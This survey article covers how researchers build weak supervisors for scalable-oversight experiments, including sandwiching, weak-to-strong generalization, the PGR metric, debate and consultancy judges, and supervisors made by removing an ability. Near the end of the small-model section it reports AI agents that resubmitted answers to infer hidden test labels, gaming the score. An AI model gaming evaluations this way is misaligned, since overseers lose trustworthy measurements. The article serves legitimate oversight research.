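# Ways to construct a weak supervisor for AI oversight experiments

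## Why oversight experiments need an artificial weak supervisor

In research on AI oversight, a weak supervisor is a person or a model whose labels or verdicts train or check a more capable model, the strong model. Researchers create weak supervisors deliberately. They may use a small model, a copy of the strong model with something removed, a person without the subject knowledge, a person short of time, or a judge who cannot see the evidence. Each represents the people who may one day have to oversee AI systems that outperform them. The experiments are meant to show in advance whether such oversight can work and which methods improve it. How far the results apply to real oversight depends a good deal on how the experimenters made the supervisor weak.

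### The oversight problem

Developers steer today's language models largely with human feedback. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters mistake bad work for good, the reward model learns to make the same mistake.

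Raters already make such mistakes. In a study cited in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. More capable models would make the raters' job harder. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Humans could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

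Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the ability to give models reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. The paper also points out that scalable oversight was hard to study in 2022 because no system broadly exceeded human abilities.

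Models have become far more capable since then, but a second obstacle would remain even if experimenters had a fully superhuman system. To score an oversight method, they need the correct answers, which they withhold from the supervisor during the test. Burns and colleagues note that nobody will have those answers for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. Experiments therefore have to use tasks that somebody can already check. A fully competent supervisor would find the right answers to such tasks alone, and experimenters would learn nothing about oversight. So they must find or create a less competent supervisor.

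### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed the design on which most of this work builds. Her opening example was health advice from GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed able in principle to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. In practice, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded. Telling whether they had succeeded is the harder part. As Bowman and colleagues observe when retelling the example, the model had also memorized debunked research and uninformed posts, so users could not simply trust its answers.

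Cotra's recipe places the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. Hence the name sandwiching. The less capable group supervises, with whatever assistance the researchers can devise, and tries to reproduce the judgments of the more capable group. She suggested several versions:

- people who cannot program supervise a coding model, and software engineers set the standard;
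- people who know very little about economics or physics supervise long answers to questions in those fields;
- people who speak only English or only French supervise a translation model, perhaps with a dictionary.

Cotra expected the assistance to include models that explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, and ways of splitting a problem among many people. She limited sandwiching to what she calls "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write an adequate automatic score. This excludes Go, because the rules of the game settle who won, and that signal was enough to train AlphaGo Zero to play better than any human.

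Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental procedure and ran a first, simplified version on exam questions and a timed reading test. Their non-expert participants understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably apply it. The experts only check the result at the end. Until then, the non-experts may not use anything from the experts, including what they have already written, because future supervisors would have no experts to turn to. In the full procedure, the non-experts work until they are convinced they have succeeded, and the experts then check whether that confidence was justified. A method passes if non-experts can use it correctly on the first attempt, without the experts' corrections, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

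Cotra argues from continuity that success in a sandwiching experiment is evidence about models that no expert can check. If the same aids work in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, and no expert knowledge has leaked into the aids, there is no particular reason for them to fail just when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This argument is persuasive for a small step, but less so for a large one. It also assumes that the non-experts in the experiment relate to their model roughly as future experts will relate to theirs.

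A reader of Cotra's post raised a different doubt, that health advice is a favorable case because people mostly agree on what makes it good. When people disagree about that standard, it is unclear who belongs in the upper half of the sandwich. The experiments have mostly avoided this problem by using questions with one correct answer.

That choice also made the experiments cheaper. If a dataset already contains the correct answers, those can replace the experts, and language models can replace the non-experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses language models this way and gives lower cost and faster work as its reasons. Another reader of Cotra's post suggested that people who could solve a task can also act as the non-experts if they are given too little time or denied relevant facts. A supervisor built in any of these ways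 stands in for future humans overseeing more capable AI, and it may represent them well or badly.

### Labeling data and judging answers

A supervisor can act as a labeler or a judge. A labeler answers a set of cases unaided. Its answers, including any mistakes, are the weak labels, and the strong model that trains on them is called the student. A judge gives a verdict on an answer or an argument, often after the strong model has had a chance to explain or persuade.

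Labeling and judging can overlap in practice, since developers may use a judge's verdicts as a training signal, but they fail in different ways. A labeler gets no input from the strong model, and the main risk is that the strong model learns the labeler's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hope it will do better than that, because it may already represent the task well after its general training and need the labels only to indicate which task is wanted. With a judge, the main risk is that the strong model persuades the judge to give a wrong verdict.

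The usual measure for labelers is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It combines three scores, all measured against the ground truth. The weak score is the supervisor's own. The strong ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct answers. The weak-to-strong score is what the student reaches when it trains on the weak labels. Then

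PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student answers 70%, and the strong ceiling is 80%, then the student has closed 10 of the 20 points and the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 1 if the student does as well as it would with correct labels, 0 if it only matches its supervisor, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a far smaller model.

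Because PGR is a ratio, it can mislead when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78%, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 79%, the PGR is again 0.5, but the student beats the supervisor by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. PGR is safer to interpret alongside the three scores used to calculate it.

Experimenters usually report a judge's accuracy, meaning how often its verdict matches the ground truth, and compare it across several procedures. One such procedure is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a judge, usually for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so an opponent's criticism should help the judge more than a clever falsehood misleads it.

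In consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case variant of RLHF. Their consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, which makes explicit a dishonesty that might otherwise arise only occasionally. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. This is closer to ordinary use, where a model gives the answer it rates as best, and lets experimenters see whether the judge catches the strong model's own mistakes or approves them.

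Kenton and colleagues warn that ordinary consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because half of the consultants argue for something false. An experiment that finds debate beats consultancy therefore also needs to test the same judge answering alone, to check whether debate helps at all.

### Ways of being weak

Casper and colleagues describe three ways human oversight can fail, which also apply to artificial supervisors. First, people make simple mistakes when they lack time, attention or care. Second, they misjudge when they see only part of what happened. In one experiment, people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by rating flat images of its movements. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching for it. Third, some tasks are too hard for people to evaluate even with full information about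 what happened and plenty of time. This can happen because a supervisor doesn't know the relevant facts or because it can't follow the reasoning, and an experimenter can separate these two causes.

A supervisor may have less knowledge, reasoning skill, time or information than the strong model. If the weakness would disappear once both saw the same material, the experiment contains an information gap. If a difference in knowledge or reasoning skill would remain, it contains an ability gap. Time limits fall somewhere in between. A reader with five minutes for a long story has the whole text but can read only a fraction of it, and Casper and colleagues note that limits on time can amount to partial information.

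Information gaps are easy to create and measure. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid a text from judges who were "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. They acknowledge that future models may outdo their supervisors in ways other than having more information. Kenton and colleagues expect that in the long run superhuman AI will differ from people in many abilities, including mathematical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they want experiments to include such differences too. The example of the million lines of code supports this view, because the supervisor could already open every file and a rule that revealed more of the code would not help.

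### The QuALITY reading test

Many of the experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are science fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. Bowman and colleagues describe the typical text as a short story of about 5,000 words that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

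The question writers first read each text in full. Two groups of readers then tested every question, one of them with no time limit. The other group saw the question, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had 5 seconds to choose an answer. If most of the timed readers got a question wrong, it went into the "hard" half of the dataset, which holds 3,360 questions. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers without a time limit, the majority answer was correct 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% on the hard questions.

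Experimenters using QuALITY can control how much weaker a judge is than someone who has read the full story. They can hide the story from the judge or allow only five minutes with it. Because the stories are fiction, a judge who has not read one can hardly guess the answer from general knowledge. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran with QuALITY stories, the judge began by giving each of two possible answers a probability between 45% and 55%. However, an educated adult could close the whole gap by reading for half an hour. QuALITY is therefore well suited to studying supervisors who lack time or information, but not those who would still be puzzled after reading everything.

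### Four questions to ask of any stand-in

The usefulness of an oversight experiment may depend on whether the artificial supervisor is weak in the same way that people will be. A supervisor who lacks a text needs accurate quotations from it. One who cannot follow a proof needs it broken into steps, or a reason to trust it that does not depend on following it. A method that works for the first supervisor may not help the second at all, even if their scores were similar at the start.

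Scores also don't show which cases a supervisor gets wrong. Two supervisors may each label 70 of 100 cases correctly, while one errs at random and the other fails on the 30 hardest. They have the same accuracy but different error structures, meaning different patterns of cases they get wrong. A student has little to learn from random errors, whereas it can mistake consistent ones for part of the task. It therefore matters whether the stand-in errs on the cases that people would get wrong. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of today's weak models may differ in kind from those that humans will make when they try to supervise superhuman models.

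Even when an artificial supervisor makes errors in the right places, those errors may be easy or hard for the strong model to predict. A student that can predict its supervisor's answers can also reproduce them, and if it did so on every case, it would get exactly the supervisor's score and a PGR of 0. Models trained on human writing will probably become very good at predicting what people think and say, including their misconceptions. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al.) warns that its results may be inflated because its strong models had no comparable training in imitating small models. An artificial supervisor whose errors are hard for the student to predict can therefore make weak supervision look safer than it is.

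The fourth question, which applies mainly to judges, is whether the stand-in responds to help and persuasion as people do. Models trained with human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, and Casper and colleagues note that this can earn them better ratings. A model acting as judge might be more or less swayed by that confidence than a person, and it might also benefit less from a good argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the weaker AI judges made no comparable gain. Testing debate on the AI judges alone would have given little reason to recommend it for people.

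## Small pretrained models that label data for a larger model

The easiest weak supervisor to build is a smaller version of the strong model. It can label tens of thousands of examples quickly, and experimenters control how weak it is by choosing its size. Later studies have mostly kept the design that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2023.

### How the experiment works

The OpenAI team used a series of language models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4 but very different sizes. Pretraining is the general training on large amounts of text that comes before any training for a particular task. The largest model in the series used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. For each task, the researchers:

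1. fine-tuned a small model, meaning that they trained it further on this one task, using half of the data and the correct answers;
2. had the small model label the other half;
3. fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels;
4. fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the strong ceiling.

The supervisor is weak only because it is small. It has trained on correct answers to many similar questions and still gets a good share of them wrong. The student receives the same questions, so the two models differ in ability but not in the information they are given.

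Nothing in the procedure tells the student which labels are wrong, so any accuracy beyond the supervisor's has to come from pretraining.

### Language tasks, chess and preference data

For the language tasks, the researchers took 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They turned every item into a yes/no question and balanced the answers so guessing would score 50%. Students almost always beat their supervisors. Even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, the PGR was above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size is encouraging because in real oversight the student is the part that will keep growing.

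The chess results showed the opposite pattern. The models read the moves of a game and had to find the best next move in a puzzle from the website Lichess. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

The pretraining data included chess games, so the larger models could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. An appendix shows that training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse than they were before fine-tuning. The PGR can hide this decline because it measures progress from the supervisor's score, not from the student's original score.

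The third task comes closest to real oversight. OpenAI trains reward models for ChatGPT on human comparisons between possible responses. A small model learned from half of those comparisons and then labeled the other half. Larger models trained on its labels recovered only about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the small model was not much smaller than they were. Burns and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They leave open why preference data is so much harder than the language tasks.

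Some remedies helped on one kind of task and not on others. In bootstrapping, the small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next size up. This improved the chess results but made little difference on language tasks and none on preference data. Training the student first on the text of the responses, without the preference labels, raised the PGR on preference data by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

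### The confidence loss

The most effective remedy on language tasks changed the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student for departing from a weak label even when the student is right. The researchers added a term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is f(x) rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two predictions, and α is the weight given to the student's own prediction. The researchers chose t so that half of the predictions in each batch rounded to 1. Over the first fifth of training, they raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

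Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, which is above the threshold. Ordinary training pulls the student down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the two terms together pull it toward 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so the student's answer stays "yes".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and Burns and colleagues say in OpenAI's announcement of the research that it does not work on the ChatGPT preference data. The formula treats the student's justified and mistaken disagreements with the supervisor alike, so it should help most when the student's initial predictions are already good, as they are likely to be for a large model on a familiar language task.

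### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, ordinary training would make the student copy its supervisor perfectly, so the student's gains depend on imperfect copying. On preference data, when the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before the end of the first pass through the training data because the student was learning the supervisor's errors.

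Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on preference data and 15 on language tasks. But finding that moment requires ground-truth labels, so real supervisors could not use this method.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that in large studies of distillation, where one model trains on another's outputs, the student's advantage eventually collapses as the number of labeled examples grows. This happens even when the student has far more capacity than its teacher. A reported PGR therefore depends partly on how many labels the experimenters used and when they stopped training.

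Burns and colleagues also measured how much students copied their supervisors by counting how often the two gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. After ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students must have repeated some of their supervisors' mistakes.

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit its training data. The paper suggests that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when data is limited. The confidence loss further reduced how often students copied the supervisor's labels, mostly where those labels were wrong.

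### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

The first reason is imitation. Future models will have had far more practice predicting people than GPT-4 had predicting small models, so the finding that larger students copy their supervisors less may not hold when the supervisors are human, and larger students might even copy them more.

Students gained little when the supervisor was easy to imitate. When the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, so that the student could simply copy it, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 under ordinary training and from about 0.8 to about 0.05 under the confidence loss. Students also gained little from supervisors that were easy to imitate because they used only a subset of the student's own internal features.

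The second reason is what the paper calls pretraining leakage. The pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the tasks, very probably including simple science questions like those in one of the datasets. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after full fine-tuning, so their knowledge was easy to elicit. No human text demonstrates superhuman skill. A future model might instead learn such skill by trial and error, and weak labels might not elicit it as easily.

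Burns and colleagues partly address the leakage problem with an image test. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a DINO model, which had learned from images without category labels. They left DINO's network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using AlexNet's labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42.

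Weak labels can thus bring out an ability that nobody demonstrated to the model in pretraining. The test still falls short of testing superhuman knowledge, because people can name the objects in the pictures themselves. It also does not reduce the imitation problem, since DINO had no more practice predicting AlexNet's errors than GPT-4 had predicting those of small language models.

### Replication and the role of pretraining

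The percentages from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old. Students have also outperformed weaker supervisors in experiments with other models. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to label data for Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

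At this scale, the confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the OpenAI results, in which the method helped mainly when the gap between supervisor and student was larger. EleutherAI also tried letting the student relabel its own training data and dropping the labels that conflicted most with the student's internal representations. Neither helped consistently. EleutherAI concludes that someone would still have to verify that a student has generalized as intended, and that this requires a more reliable signal than ordinary human labels.

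If the student's advantage comes from pretraining, it should be absent early in pretraining and appear later. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with 154 pretraining snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each snapshot was the student of a model with about a billion parameters and had to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots, did not beat their supervisor. Later ones did, and then their scores leveled off.

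The paper also proves a version of this in a simplified setting. It replaces pretraining with a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the data varies most. A student that starts from a random position learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the correct solution moves toward it until its error reaches a floor. The upper bound on that floor contains the term 2φ²/μ², where φ is an upper limit on how much the supervisor's errors distort the training signal and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the correct solution.

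Yao and colleagues found that a snapshot made a better student if a linear classifier could easily read the relevant concept from its internal activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, how easily the concept could be read accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. Part of this relationship follows from the experiment's design, because these students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen network.

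The OpenAI study offers independent support because it fine-tuned whole networks. Fine-tuning on flawed labels from a weak model made the right answers easier to find in the larger model's activations. A linear classifier trained on correct answers scored 72% on average on the original model's activations and 78% after fine-tuning.

### Choosing which labels to trust

If some weak labels are much more reliable than others, the student could train on only the reliable ones. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only their supervisor's most confident labels. This helped when the supervisor's overall accuracy was about 60% and stopped helping once it reached 70% to 80%.

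Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use the supervisor's internal activations instead. They train a small network on questions with known answers to predict from these activations whether the supervisor's answer is right. They then apply the network to questions without known answers and keep the labels it scores highest. The table shows some of their results as percentages of test questions answered correctly. The last three columns compare students trained on equal numbers of examples.

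| Task | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition math | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

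In the three Qwen3 rows, training on trusted weak labels comes close to training on correct ones, and in chess it does better. The filter also changes which chess puzzles the student sees, favoring easier ones. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's answers, the 14B student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's moves. The choice of puzzles therefore explains most of the advantage over ordinary training on correct answers.

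The general knowledge row is another case where the PGR can be high without much help from the weak labels. The untrained student scores so far above its supervisor that its PGR would be 0.78 before any training on weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student's score, which is more informative when the student is capable. On that scale, unfiltered weak labels recover 87% of the improvement that correct labels would add, and trusted ones recover 101%.

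Filtering also made bootstrapping work again. When each chess student supervised the next larger model, starting with the 0.6B model, the final 14B student reached 48.2%.

Two requirements limit the method's use for human oversight. It needs correct answers to similar questions, and it works less well when the format changes, for instance from multiple choice to chess. It also needs access to the supervisor's activations, which nobody can get from a human labeler. A version for people would need another way to tell when they are likely to be wrong.

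*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) returned to preference data, again with a small Qwen supervisor and a larger Qwen student. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97.

One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the prediction the strong model made before training. When the label looks unreliable, the method follows the strong model's prediction.

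Not all of these methods work in other settings. The best one also worked on math and coding data, but another worked on math and failed on code. When the researchers tried the label-reliability method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the untrained model's preferences being too weak to correct the labels.

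The agents could also submit answers for scoring any number of times, and some used the scores to work out the hidden test labels. On coding problems, some ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. Scores like these show that the gap on a particular dataset can be closed, but showing that the weak supervision closed it requires an untouched dataset.

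### The small model as critic

Labeling may be the wrong job for a weak supervisor. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the small model comments on the strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. The critic does not have to know the right answer; pointing out a missing condition or an untested case may be enough.

In one test, Qwen3-1.7B criticized the answers of Qwen3-8B to 60 competition math problems. The critic alone solved 40% of them. Its comments raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, comments from a 3.8B model raised a 14B model's score only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gain was larger, from 83.8% to 90.4%, when the strong model had 16 attempts and needed only one to be right.

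Criticism appeared to help most on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. But the strong model also got a second try, and the comparison does not include a model that revises its answer without comments. With 16 attempts, the model scored 77.8% without criticism, 90.8% with it, and 88.0% when the researchers chose harmful comments. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the second try itself, although on GPQA harmful comments eliminated the gain.

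The paper then trains the strong model to answer as if it had already received good criticism. On held-out science questions, its average score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The training uses a comment only if the revised answer is correct, and checking that requires the ground truth, so the small model is not the only supervisor. In real oversight, someone would have to tell good comments from bad ones without knowing the answers.

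### How well a small model represents human supervisors

A small model reproduces the ability gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model well. It makes mistakes because it lacks competence, so giving it the strong model's information would not remove them. Unlike random errors, these mistakes also follow patterns that the strong model can learn. When the OpenAI team compared artificial error patterns with the same error rate, the results differed widely.

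The supervisor's training is less realistic, because it learns from correct answers to the same kind of questions it later labels, whereas people overseeing superhuman AI may face work unlike anything they have been able to check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student did worse than its supervisor. Using several supervisors and learning how much weight to give each one made training more robust, and the most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight. Standard experiments keep the questions similar throughout, so they are likely to overstate how well weak labels work on unfamiliar questions.

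The result also depends on how similar the two models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 language tasks, measuring how much the two models' answers agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a pair chosen today may behave differently from a pair chosen in 2023. It is unknown how closely human errors will resemble those of a future model, and experiments with pairs of language models cannot determine this.

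A small model is also worse than a large one at almost everything, so these experiments cannot show which missing ability caused a result. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) acknowledges that its supervisors and students differ only in size, while future strong models may also differ in reasoning and planning. The supervisors in all of these studies are machines. To test directly whether this matters, Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders label data for the strongest models available and seeing whether the results look similar.

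## Copies of the strong model with an ability removed

To learn which missing ability affects a result, experimenters can copy the strong model and remove one ability at a time. They might hide part of its internal representation, remove its access to a tool, or make it answer without reasoning first. The supervisor keeps everything else, including the strong model's other weaknesses.

### Hiding part of the internal representation

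The clearest example is a small experiment in an appendix to "Weak-to-Strong Generalization". When a language model processes a question, it produces an internal representation, a long list of numbers from which a linear classifier can predict the answer. Burns and colleagues recorded these numbers, called features, as a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 series processed simple science questions from the SciQ dataset. They then built a family of classifiers M_k, each using only the first k of the d features, so that M_d uses all of them.

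The supervisor, M_k, learned from 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000. Student classifiers with access to more features then trained on those labels. A student can reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the first k features the supervisor's weights and every other feature a weight of zero.

The students did hardly any better than their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors' labels much more often than those labels were correct, so they had learned many of the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the data was limited and the training included a mild penalty on large weights.

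The researchers then replaced M_k's labels with correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match M_k's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. This is because the correct answer remains the more likely label for every kind of question when all labels have the same chance of being wrong and that chance is below one half. With enough data, the classifier that best fits these labels therefore answers correctly, whereas the one that best fits M_k's labels is M_k itself.

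A third version combined the two kinds of error. The researchers took the labels of M_300, which uses 300 features, and flipped some of the labels at random. A student with all the features roughly matched the accuracy of M_300's original labels, so it had filtered out the random noise but gained little beyond that.

This result matters for interpreting other experiments whose labels contain both random and systematic errors. If M_300 were right 80% of the time and the researchers flipped a random fifth of its labels, 68% of the labels would be correct (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A student that scored 80% would have gained 12 points over its labels without correcting any of M_300's systematic mistakes. People who are both careless and misinformed could produce labels like these, and a student that outperformed them might only have averaged out the carelessness.

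Theoretical work suggests that a student can sometimes outperform a supervisor it is able to copy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes linear regression in which supervisor and student have the same features and training rule. The student outperforms the supervisor only if the number of weak labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it copies the supervisor's errors. Within that range, the student has too little data to copy the supervisor fully, and it may lose more of the supervisor's noise than of its useful signal.

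In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study simple networks that differ only in width. For one class of target, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to about a quarter. But the result depends on when training stops. Earlier work reviewed in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that early stopping is essential in such networks when the student is much wider than its supervisor.

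The SciQ experiment tests an extremely predictable supervisor, M_k, which is a case that small pretrained supervisors do not cover. People may be similarly predictable to future models, so the poor results of M_k's students are a warning about ordinary training on human labels. The experiment is less informative about which human weaknesses matter, because the researchers know exactly which features M_k lacks, but a feature's position in the list does not show what knowledge it carries.

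### Taking away a tool

Removing a tool creates a weakness that is easier to describe. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some AI debaters and consultants but never to the judge. The judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 100 grade-school math problems.

They did not rely on the judge's accuracy to compare procedures. A judge who believed everything would be right over 90% of the time if Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which answer to defend, because the model usually chose the correct one. Yet that judge would be checking nothing. Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth:

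ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after the system argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the system argues for that one. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29.

With a related scoring rule that avoids infinite values, debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on its format. The judge scored 1.24 when answering alone and 1.23 after reading a single argument. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, so questioning the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

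These figures do not isolate the effect of the judge lacking a calculator. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was also a weaker model from a different company than the debaters, and the averages combine debaters with a calculator and debaters without one. A calculator was also less useful for spotting the wrong answers, because the researchers had asked for conceptual errors, such as confusing "more" with "less", which a judge could miss even after checking all the arithmetic. They asked for these because debaters with calculators would be unlikely to add two numbers wrongly.

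A better-controlled version would use the same model as debater and judge, on problems that require long calculations. The judge would understand the method but, without a calculation tool, be unable to check the result quickly. Removing other tools would create different weaknesses. A judge without a search engine, for example, would mainly lack information.

### Switching off step-by-step reasoning

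Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this off without changing the model's weights. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used this setting on small Qwen3 models. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, where guessing would score about 50%.

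| Type of comparison | 1.7B, reasoning on | 1.7B, reasoning off | 4B, reasoning on | 4B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.0 | 86.5 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 46.6 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 71.7 | 71.6 | 87.7 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.9 | 65.8 | 96.1 | 77.1 |

With reasoning turned off, the 4B judge lost almost nothing on ordinary chat but about 19 points on both difficult chat and reasoning tasks. So the missing ability matters mainly when the better response is not obvious. The judge was also easier to distract. When the researchers made the worse response longer, the judge's consistency score was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

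Help from a stronger model recovered part of the loss. With reasoning off, the 4B judge scored 77.1% on the reasoning comparisons. A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised that to 85.7%, still about 10 points below the judge's score with reasoning on. Oversight research needs comparisons like this one, because testing the same model with its reasoning restored shows how much of the loss the help recovered.

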